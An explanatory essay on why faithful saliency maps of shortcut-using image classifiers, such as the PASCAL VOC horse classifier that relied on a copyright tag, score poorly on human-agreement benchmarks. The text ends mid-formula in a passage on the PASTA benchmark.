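# Faithful saliency maps of shortcut-using image classifiers, and why they look wrong to people

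## What do saliency maps show, and how do plausibility and faithfulness differ?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to a model's output. It is usually shown as a heatmap over the image, with stronger colours for higher scores. Researchers compute these maps because image-recognition networks are too large and complex to interpret directly. Even when a network is almost always right, nobody, including its builders, may know which parts of an image its answers depend on. Some networks depend on features that people would consider irrelevant, such as a line of text in the corner of a photograph. A correct map of such a network highlights the text, which looks wrong to most viewers.

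### From class score to map

An image classifier takes an image's pixels as numbers and returns one number, the class score, for each category it has learned. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made their early saliency maps with a network that had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs. A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities, but Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores because a fall in the score for "cat" can by itself raise the probability of "dog".

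Each training photograph had one label for the whole image, and the label didn't indicate where the dog was. Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels, so anything in the picture that helps predict the label can contribute to the scores.

An attribution method computes those contributions to produce a map. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights could serve as the map. A deep network is more complicated, but near any one image it behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. The map of Simonyan and colleagues shows the size of the gradient at every pixel and takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

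A gradient map can miss an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x a score of zero, although only x could have raised the output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline (for photographs, commonly a black image) and moves in a straight line to the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in each pixel. In the example, with a baseline of x = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the rise in the output. In general, the scores add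 up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper inside the network, at the last layer that still keeps track of position. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks for which Selvaraju and colleagues give a size), so it marks regions rather than fine detail.

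Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. In the basic version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, described, each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in. A unit with a share of 6 that received 2 from one neighbour and 1 from another passes back 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel scores sum to the output:

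f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for image x, and each R is the score of one of the image's d pixels. A positive score counts as evidence for the category and a negative score as evidence against it.

A sum rule of this kind is a weak guarantee. Bach and colleagues pointed out that many different maps satisfy it, some meaningless, and they constructed a rule that conserves the total while giving every pixel the same sign as the prediction. Stricter requirements narrow the choice but still leave more than one option. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result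 over the other seems "somewhat subjective". A recent taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), notes that several different sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but also that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Any map therefore reflects both the model and a convention for dividing credit, and the convention can make the map wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

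### Clever Hans and the shortcut

In 1904 a horse named Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions in experiments reported in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped it correctly in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Without realizing it, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right count. Pfungst finally produced the signal on purpose by asking for 13 and staying bent over until he had counted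 20, and Hans tapped 20.

Finding out what the horse's answers depended on took an intervention, a deliberate change to what the horse could see or what the questioner knew. Months of watching the horse answer correctly had not settled the question.

Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for models that give right answers for a similar reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied it to several, including a classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag on the photographs. The more general term is "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Researchers also use the word for the cue such a rule relies on, which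 predicts the label in the available data but is not part of what the task is meant to test. A Clever Hans classifier gets its right answers by using a shortcut.

Ordinary training does not discourage this, because it reduces the average error over the training examples, and that average is the same whether the model gets an example right by the horse or by the tag. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that a model tends to favour a cue of this kind when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn. They also describe a "simplicity bias", in which networks tend to rely on simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as the shape of an object, even when both predict the label equally well. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the shortcut works on them too,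 and accuracy looks excellent.

However, this definition depends on human judgement, because people decide what a task is "meant to test". Measurements of the model alone can show whether it uses a cue, but they cannot settle whether that cue is a shortcut.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observed that researchers had been using two different criteria for a good interpretation, often without noticing. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They were writing about models that process language, where the heatmaps lie over words, but the same distinction applies to heatmaps over pixels.

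An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose engineers train a second program on explanations written by people, then use it to explain the original model's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible because it learned to write that way, but nothing makes them reflect how the original model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

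They also imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because they would distrust an answer when its heatmap looked silly. Yet the heatmaps would have no connection to how the model reached its decisions. So an explanation can be plausible, and even useful, without being at all faithful.

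They concluded from this that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human-provided labels. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The argument seems right about judging by eye, but it still allows experiments on the model, such as deleting the words that a heatmap ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes.

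Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly wrote that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which nobody could take in. As a reference for testing faithfulness, they covered patches of an image one by one and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM maps and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older method, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM was more faithful by this measure, but its maps were still far from closely matching the reference.

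Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, which may be part of its appeal. Annotators mark the region they consider relevant, and a computer calculates how much the map overlaps with it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), which criticizes this practice in explainable AI (XAI), reports that a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 found 181 that tested a new explanation method quantitatively. Of these, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. The critique traces the habit to ordinary classification, where human labels are the standard of correctness. But an explanation concerns how a particular model decides, and an annotator who has never examined that model cannot supply the right answer.

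The expectation that a saliency map should highlight the object goes back to the researchers who developed the methods. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to coincide with the object, and Selvaraju and colleagues counted locating the target category as one mark of a "good" visual explanation. This is a fair expectation for a model that recognises objects by their appearance, but people often compute a map because they don't know whether the model does so.

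### Three kinds of evidence

Distinguishing three kinds of evidence clears up much of the confusion. The evidence people would use is whatever a person would point to to justify the label, and annotators can outline it. The evidence the model uses is whatever in the image its score depends on, which can't be seen directly and has to be found through experiments. The evidence the map shows is the pixels or regions with high scores in the map.

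Plausibility is how closely the evidence shown in a saliency map matches the evidence people would use, and faithfulness is how closely it matches the evidence the model uses. Comparing the model's evidence directly with people's tests whether the model does the task in the intended way, so a mismatch between those two doesn't mean the map is wrong.

Selvaraju and colleagues described a case that shows all three. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which people should not use to tell the two apart. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the model mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, accuracy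 on test images rose from 82% to 90%. The pattern of errors and the improvement both suggest that the model had been relying on signs of gender, as the maps indicated. Neither directly tests any single map, but together they are reasonable evidence that the maps were faithful on this point. Annotators who had marked uniforms and instruments as the relevant evidence would still have scored the same maps as poor.

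Often there is no such supporting evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, for which Integrated Gradients marks parts of the leaf as well as the insect. The leaf pixels count as errors if the map is judged by a box drawn around the butterfly. The method may have credited those pixels wrongly, or the network may actually use the leaf, in which case the map is right to include it. The box cannot show which is true, because it records only what a person would use.

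When a model relies on the same evidence as people do, a faithful map is also plausible, so it hardly matters which property a test measures. When the model relies on different evidence, as a Clever Hans classifier does, no map can be both faithful and plausible, and a faithful map will look wrong to people.

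## How did a horse classifier come to rely on a copyright tag?

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag comes from work on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that researchers used for years to compare computer-vision models. The set holds 9,963 images from Flickr, with 24,640 labelled objects in 20 classes, according to the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (SeyedMomeni et al., 2025). One photograph can contain objects from several classes, so a classifier has to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class.

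*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first described the case in a December preprint. Sebastian Bach, the lead author, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and the 2016 conference version lists Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues. The team found the copyright tag by chance while studying how much image classifiers depend on context, meaning whatever surrounds the object.

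### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

They compared two models. The older one, a Fisher vector classifier, describes an image through tens of thousands of small overlapping patches. It first shrinks the photograph to at most 480 pixels on its longer side and turns it grey. It then summarises the edges in each patch as a short list of numbers and compares that list with 256 typical patches learned from the training photographs. The Fisher vector records how the patches differ, on average, from these typical ones. The program computes one such vector for the whole image, one for each of three bands and one for each of four quarters, then joins the eight end to end into a list of roughly 330,000 numbers. A linear classifier uses a weighted sum of these numbers as the class score. The researchers trained 20 of these classifiers, one per class, on the training part of VOC 2007.

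The other model was a deep neural network already trained to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a much larger collection. The researchers fine-tuned it by continuing its training on 115,300 crops and mirror images from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They tested both models on the 2007 test photographs.

The benchmark's measure is average precision. To compute it for horses, one sorts all the test images by their horse score and checks how close to the top the real horse images come. If every horse image ranks above every other image, the average precision is 100%. The two models did almost equally well on horses, as Lapuschkin and colleagues reported again in their 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors, but not on the other animals:

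| Class | Fisher vector classifier (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

In hindsight the horse row looks suspicious, because the network leads by only about one point on horses and by 13 to 35 points on every other animal. The small lead could have had an innocent cause, since horses might have been easier to recognise from the edges in small patches. Someone choosing a horse detector from these figures would have had little reason to prefer either model.

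### What the maps showed

To see what the scores depended on, the researchers computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which they first had to adapt to Fisher vectors. The linear classifier is the easy part, because its score is already a sum with one term for each number in the vector. The next step divides each of those terms among the patches by LRP's usual proportional rule. In simplified form, the score of patch l is

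R_l = Σ_d R_d · m_d(l) / (Σ_l′ m_d(l′) + γ)

where R_d is the share of the class score that belongs to the d-th number in the vector, and m_d(l) is what patch l contributed to that number. Finally, each patch's score is spread evenly over the pixels the patch covers, which makes these maps coarser than the network's.

The term γ is needed because contributions can be positive or negative. If they nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing by it would give some patches enormous scores. Adding a constant with the same sign as the sum prevents this, but LRP's sum rule then no longer holds exactly. Bach and colleagues used this version anyway because it did best when they tested the maps.

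In a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted them, while the Fisher vector map put almost all of its relevance in the bottom-left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a small copyright tag giving the source of the photograph. They then averaged the Fisher vector maps over a sample of horse images, and the same corner stood out.

A search of the collection found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the images that contained horses. According to the 2019 paper, the tags were distinctive of horse images and had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The oversight is understandable, since people rarely look through all of a collection of nearly 10,000 photographs, and someone checking whether a picture contains a horse has no reason to read a copyright tag.

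Testing could not expose the problem either, because the test photographs carried the same tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the model had "overfitted" the dataset, but this differs from overfitting in the usual sense, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on test images.

The tag cannot account for the whole score, though. Four in five horse images had no tag, and a classifier that knew nothing else about horses would have ranked those images more or less at random, with an average precision far below 80%. Many of the remaining photographs came from riding competitions, and for these the maps marked hurdles and other equipment. So the tag was one of several cues, and it was decisive for some of the images that carried it. (The same classifier also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them.)

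### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

The obvious way to check the map was to edit the tag out of a horse photograph and run both models again. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the strong patch of relevance in the corner of its map disappeared. The network still recognised the horse, with almost no change in its score or its map.

The network is a control. Editing a photograph can leave traces, such as a smudge or an unnatural edge, that might make a classifier fail. The network's prediction stayed steady, which shows that the edit had not ruined the picture in general. The edit might still have left a trace that affected only the Fisher vector classifier.

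Adding the copyright tag to an image without a horse addresses much of that worry. The researchers made an image of a Ferrari on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it. When they added the tag, the classifier detected a horse. Damage to a picture might explain why the classifier misses a horse, but it doesn't explain well why it detects one in a picture of a car, and only when this particular tag is present.

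The meadow in the car image may have brought it close to the threshold for "horse" before the tag was added, since grass is common in photographs of horses. Adding the tag was enough to change the answer for this image, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would do the same for a car in a city street. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested removing and inserting the tag on individual photographs. An error rate over all the tagged horse images, with and without their tags, would have shown how often the tag decided the answer.

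### Testing the maps against random orderings

The edits concern one cue in one class. Before drawing conclusions from the maps, the researchers had checked whether LRP gave meaningful results for Fisher vector classifiers. They adapted a test from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). The test changes the regions with the highest map scores first and records how fast the class score falls. If the map highlights what the model depends on, the class score should fall quickly.

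Changing pixels is awkward with this kind of classifier. A blurred region can resemble sky or water, and random colours create sharp edges, so the change itself may count as evidence for some class. The researchers replaced the numerical descriptions of patches instead, drawing random substitutes from the statistical model of typical patches. In each image they replaced 10,000 descriptions out of an average of 69,000, in batches of 100, and recomputed the score after every batch. The measure is the average drop:

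A = (1/I) Σ_i ( f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) )

Here f(x) is the original score, f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) is the score after i steps, and I is the number of steps. Suppose a score starts at 2, falls to 1, then falls to 0.5 and stays there for the third step. The drops from the original score are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so A is about 1.33. If replacing in a random order brings the score only to 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, A is 0.2, so the map's order is the better guide to what matters.

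Lapuschkin and colleagues tested 5,774 correct detections from all 20 classes, repeating each test five times, and found that the order given by LRP lowered the scores more than random orders did. This is good evidence that the maps were connected to the model's behaviour, but even a rather poor map should beat chance. The researchers also used the same measure to choose among versions of LRP, so this was not an independent test of the version they chose. And because the result pools all the classes, it provides little evidence about whether any particular horse map is right.

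### Why one model learned the tag and the other did not

The 2019 paper gives several reasons, the first of which is how the Fisher vector is built. Each quarter of the image has its own block of numbers in the vector. A horse can appear anywhere, at any size and from any side, so it affects many numbers, and these effects vary from picture to picture. The tag looks much the same each time and usually sits in the same place, so it affects the same block. A linear classifier can use the tag by giving large weights to a few numbers in that block.

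The training data made it easier for the classifier to rely on the tag. VOC 2007 is small and not very varied, so it had few examples to teach the classifier what horses have in common across different settings. The network had already been trained on the far larger ImageNet dataset, which has categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), and had learned visual patterns that distinguish them from other things. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly had to regroup what the network already recognised under the new labels.

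This account is reasonable, but the comparison was not designed to test it. The two models differ in architecture, prior training, input resolution, and the edition of PASCAL VOC they were trained on. The network's input was 227 pixels square, roughly half the scale of the Fisher vector classifier's, so small lettering would have been harder to detect. Any of these differences might explain why the network ignored the tag. Separating them would require training both models on the same tagged photographs at the same size, then repeating the training without the ImageNet stage.

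The network used shortcuts too. When the researchers later grouped its maps by similarity, they found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make images square.

### What the map established and what the edits established

The edits showed that the Fisher vector classifier's output depended on the corner its map highlights. By the standard of plausibility, that map is still a failure and the network's horse map is good, because the corner contains no part of a horse. The researchers' measure, which compares relevance outside and inside the box drawn around an object, counts the corner as context. A map of the same decision that highlighted the horse would have looked better, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge the model.

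The map helped mainly by showing the researchers where to look. The photographs contained many details that someone could have cut out or pasted in, and in almost a decade nobody had thought to try the tag. But the map alone could not show that the tag mattered. Lettering has sharp edges and strong contrast, and an attribution method might mark it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the horse case in *Feature salience*, arguing that a marked watermark is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

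The objection applies much less to the edits, because their effects show in the classifier's output without any map. Even if LRP had never existed, removing the tag from the horse photo would have made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to the Ferrari photo would have made the classifier report a horse. These results are the evidence that the model used the tag, and therefore that the map was right to mark it.

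Other parts of the explanation still depend on the maps. The edits do not show that the maps were right to assign almost all of the relevance in the original photograph to the corner and so little to the horse's body. Removing the tag could have changed the decision even if both had contributed to it. The car image shows that the classifier could output "horse" with no horse present, but it doesn't measure how much a real horse contributed when there was one. The evidence that the classifier relied on the tag across the whole class also comes mostly from the averaged map, together with the count of tagged photographs.

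## Why does a correct map of such a classifier fail a test of human agreement?

A human-agreement benchmark would give the Fisher vector classifier's map of the tagged horse photograph one of the lowest possible scores, although the edits had shown that the map correctly marked the corner. Such benchmarks compare a map with a human mask (the region that annotators marked as the object or the relevant evidence) or with a record of where people looked, and their formulas don't include the classifier.

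### How the scores work

Let S_p be the map's score for pixel p, with negative values set to zero, and let H be the set of pixels in the human mask.

The Pointing Game uses only the pixel with the highest score:

PG = 1 if the pixel with the largest S_p lies in H, and 0 otherwise

The average over many images is the hit rate.

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares whole regions. The evaluator picks a threshold, keeps the set B of pixels that score above it, and computes

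IoU = |H ∩ B| / |H ∪ B|

IoU is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. IoU and Pointing Game scores can differ sharply. If a map marks only a horse's head, 300 pixels of a 3,000-pixel mask, it scores 1 on the Pointing Game and 0.10 on IoU. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) reports both for this reason. IoU is lower for a map that concentrates on part of the object, while the Pointing Game score can depend on a single stray pixel.

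The share of relevance inside the mask needs no threshold:

Share = Σ_(p in H) S_p / Σ_(all p) S_p

Correlation suits human attention, which comes in degrees. An eye tracker, or the combined selections of several annotators, gives each pixel an attention value A_p, and

r = Σ (S_p − S̄)(A_p − Ā) / √( Σ (S_p − S̄)² · Σ (A_p − Ā)² )

where S̄ and Ā are averages over all pixels. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) applied a score of this type to chest X-rays, with the agreement between radiologists as the standard of comparison. On one version of the score, a model came almost level with the radiologists. The paper also notes that radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including those that a particular image doesn't contain. Their gaze therefore records where they searched as well as what decided their answer.

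Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in the conference version of *Analyzing Classifiers*, defined the outside-inside ratio for their comparison of the Fisher vector classifier with the neural network:

μ = [ (1/|P_out|) Σ_(q in P_out) S_q ] / [ (1/|P_in|) Σ_(p in P_in) S_p ]

P_in and P_out are the pixels inside and outside the box around the object. A ratio of 1 means pixels outside the box receive as much relevance, on average, as pixels inside it, and a lower ratio means the map concentrates on the object. The researchers intended the ratio to measure how much context a classifier uses, and they warned that boxes are imprecise. For example, a box around an aeroplane climbing at an angle contains a lot of sky.

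### A worked example

Suppose an image measures 100 by 100 pixels. The horse is in a box of 3,000 pixels, a copyright tag covers 100 pixels outside the box, and the classifier relies entirely on the tag.

The correct map of this decision puts all its relevance on the tag. A uniform map gives every pixel the same score. An edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the classifier, puts 60% of its total score in the box because the horse has more detail than the sky. We assume that the other 40% is spread evenly over the 7,000 pixels outside the box.

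| Map | Share of relevance in the box | Outside-inside ratio | Share of relevance in the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the tag | 0 | infinite | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Edge filter | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.006 |

The uniform map gets 0.30 because the box covers 30% of the image. For the edge filter, the average is 0.40/7,000 outside the box and 0.60/3,000 inside it, so the ratio of outside to inside is 0.29. The correct map also gets 0 from the Pointing Game and from IoU, and its correlation with the box is about −0.07. It ranks last, behind even the uniform map, which contains no information. The edge filter ranks first, although it uses no information about the classifier.

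Scoring the same maps against the tag reverses their order, although only the region used for comparison has changed. Lettering has sharp edges, so a real edge filter might put 5% of its total on the tag and overtake the uniform map, but it would still score far below the correct map.

Bang and colleagues measured a reversal like this in real networks. They put a small coloured square in the top-left corner of images of handwritten digits and trained two networks to recognise the digits. The colour always indicated the digit in one network's training images and was random in the other's. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on images where the colour matched the digit. When the researchers randomised the colours, the accuracy of the network trained on matching colours fell to 46.1%. This drop shows, independently of any saliency map, that the network had been using the square.

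| Network | Peak of the map in the digit | Peak of the map in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random colours | 69.9% | 0% |
| Trained with matching colours | 4.8% | 93.7% |

Both rows come from the same attribution method, a plain gradient map. Scoring its maps against the digit makes the method look useless on the second network, even though they correctly highlighted the square in almost every image. The accuracy test had already indicated that this network relied on the square.

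### What an average hides

Benchmarks usually report one number for a class or a whole dataset. About a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007 carried the tag. Suppose that correct maps put 0 of their relevance in the box for those images and 0.70 for the others. The class average is then

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56

An average score of 0.56 would not look alarming. Maps from a very different classifier could have the same average by scoring 0.56 on every image. A histogram of the individual scores would show the difference, because the tagged images would form a separate cluster at zero.

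Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues measured similarly unremarkable outside-inside ratios for horses, 0.40 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.28 for the network. If the box covered 30% of the image, as in the worked example, about 52% of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance and 60% of the network's would lie inside it. Someone could fairly conclude from this that the Fisher vector classifier used more of the surroundings, but would have no reason to suspect that it relied on a copyright tag.

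Seven other classes had higher Fisher vector ratios than horses: boats (1.08), aeroplanes (0.70), birds (0.61), sofas (0.58), chairs and potted plants (both 0.55) and dining tables (0.49). An auditor who started with the highest ratios would have reached the water under the boats long before the horses. Comparing the two models would not have helped much either, because horses had the smallest relative gap of the six animals. The Fisher vector ratio was 1.4 times the network's for horses, compared with 1.6 times for cats and 3.6 times for birds.

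The figure of 0.40 may also indicate how strongly the tag featured in the maps. A map with 95% of its relevance outside a box that covers 30% of the image has a ratio of about 8. If a fifth of the horse images had ratios like that, a plain average over images would exceed 1.6. So either most tagged images had considerable relevance on the horse, or the calculation pooled relevance across images before dividing, which would have hidden the extreme cases.

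### Why a low score does not identify the fault

An agreement score leaves out the evidence the model uses, so the same score can arise in more than one way:

| | The map is faithful | The map is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the object** | High score | Usually a low score |
| **The model relies on something outside the mask** | Low score | High score, if the map marks the object anyway |

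A low score for human agreement could come from an inaccurate map of a sound model or an accurate map of a model that uses a shortcut. A high score is also ambiguous, because a map that doesn't depend on the model can still highlight the object, as the edge filter did.

When Sundararajan and colleagues looked for a way to test Integrated Gradients, they found it hard to separate "the misbehavior of the model versus the misbehavior of the attribution method". They cited the butterfly on its leaf as their reason for not relying on the share of relevance inside a box. Altering the highest-ranked pixels, as the LRP researchers did in a test adapted for Fisher vectors, adds another possible cause, because the class score may fall only because the altered image looks unlike anything the network saw in training. Roughly every empirical test they could think of had such a problem, so they turned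 to axioms instead.

*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to tell whether a heatmap that looks wrong to someone with domain knowledge is an artifact of the method or reflects what the network learned.

"Impossible" is accurate only for someone who has just the map and the mask, because experiments on the model can supply the missing information. Removing the tag from the horse photograph and randomising the colours of the digits both did this. Axioms help less, because they allow more than one map of the same decision.

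### Benchmarks built on human masks and ratings

Researchers have good practical reasons to build human-agreement benchmarks. A map that nobody can understand is of little use, and a set of masks can be reused for years, whereas every new user study needs new participants.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, collected masks for 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Ten online workers per photograph circled the areas that best explained the label. Combining their selections gave a graded mask, in which an animal's face tends to have more weight than the rest of its body. The researchers then trimmed each mask to the exact outline of the object, to remove background that workers had included by circling imprecisely. This also excluded any evidence outside the object, so the final mask would have left out the water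 under a boat even if all ten workers had circled it.

Mohseni and colleagues calculate the score as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the map and the mask, pixel by pixel, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. This avoids choosing a threshold, but a map can score well just because it and the mask are both dark over most of the image. In the worked example, the map of the tag would score 0.69 against the box for this reason, and a completely blank map would score 0.70. They also looked separately at errors inside and outside the object, which makes this problem easier to notice.

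Two hundred people rated Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with scores from the graded masks and at 0.27 with scores from plain object outlines. Participants penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for including background. So overlap with an outline is a rough guide even to plausibility, the property it is supposed to measure.

Mohseni and colleagues state that they assume the maps are faithful and do not measure whether they are. If the assumption holds, a mismatch with the mask must come from the classifier or from the annotators' choices. Such a mismatch can't show that one attribution method describes the classifier more accurately than another.

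Human masks are easier to justify in medicine, because many diseases have a location that specialists can outline. The CheXlocalize dataset contains such outlines for chest X-rays. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. All seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, as the trade journalist Erik Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest when the finding was small or had a complex shape, and the method located findings better when the model was more confident.

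The low scores on small and complex findings probably come at least partly from the method, since Grad-CAM's coarse cells can't trace a fine outline. The link with confidence is harder to interpret. The model may respond to the lesion when it is confident and to something else when it isn't, in which case some of the low scores reflect the model's behavior.

A later study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), used 520 findings on X-rays from the CheXpert collection. When radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, the point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes the image as a grid of patches.

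The images and the attribution method were the same for both networks, yet the transformer's hit rate was a third lower than DenseNet's. The transformer may rely less on the lesions, or Grad-CAM may describe transformers badly. The study concludes that Grad-CAM explained the transformer poorly. It reports that DenseNet's hit rate rose from 54.1% for all annotated CheXpert findings to 68.7% for the findings that the network flagged, as one would expect if it detects lesions by their appearance. The transformer's rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1% in the same comparison. This fall is a reason to distrust the transformer's maps, but it could also occur if the transformer detected findings through a shortcut.

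Hit rates also depend on the size and position of the target. DenseNet's maps had a 96.4% hit rate for enlarged hearts on X-rays from its own hospital. The heart is large and near the middle of the image, so a map that always peaked there would score a high hit rate without reflecting the model.

Comparing whole systems makes the cause even harder to find. *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 paper, uses CheXlocalize to compare the maps of its own patch-based classifier with maps of a standard network made by Grad-CAM and two related methods. Both the classifier and the attribution method change, so a difference in hit rate or IoU could come from either.

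Harvard Medical School's announcement of the 2022 results, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, explains that heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model is focusing on irrelevant parts of an image. A map that correctly showed such a focus would score lower on CheXlocalize. Saporta and colleagues are still right to conclude that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. If the highlighted spot often misses the lesion, a doctor can't treat it as a sign that the model detected the lesion, whether the map or the model is at fault.

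PASTA, the most ambitious of these benchmarks, collects opinions instead of masks. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 trained annotators give 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods, for 1,000 images and several classifiers. The annotators answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class and whether it could be trusted. The trust question is awkward for a map that marks a copyright tag, because the map may deserve trust even though the classifier doesn't.

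The researchers trained a second network to predict the ratings, so that new methods could be rated without new annotators. On the question about how people would explain the class, the best version of the network had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. An earlier version of the paper (2024) compared the predicted ratings with an existing measure of human expectations on three attribution methods. The two rankings agree only on last place, though Kazmierczak and colleagues described them as consistent. RISE is well ahead of Grad-CAM on the existing measure, while Grad-CAM is very slightly ahead in the predicted ratings.

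RISE covers random parts of the image and gives more weight to the versions that keep the class score high. Kazmierczak and colleagues used it to test what happens when predicted human approval influences the map. They replaced the usual weight with

w = λ · S_PASTA + (1 − λ) · S_class

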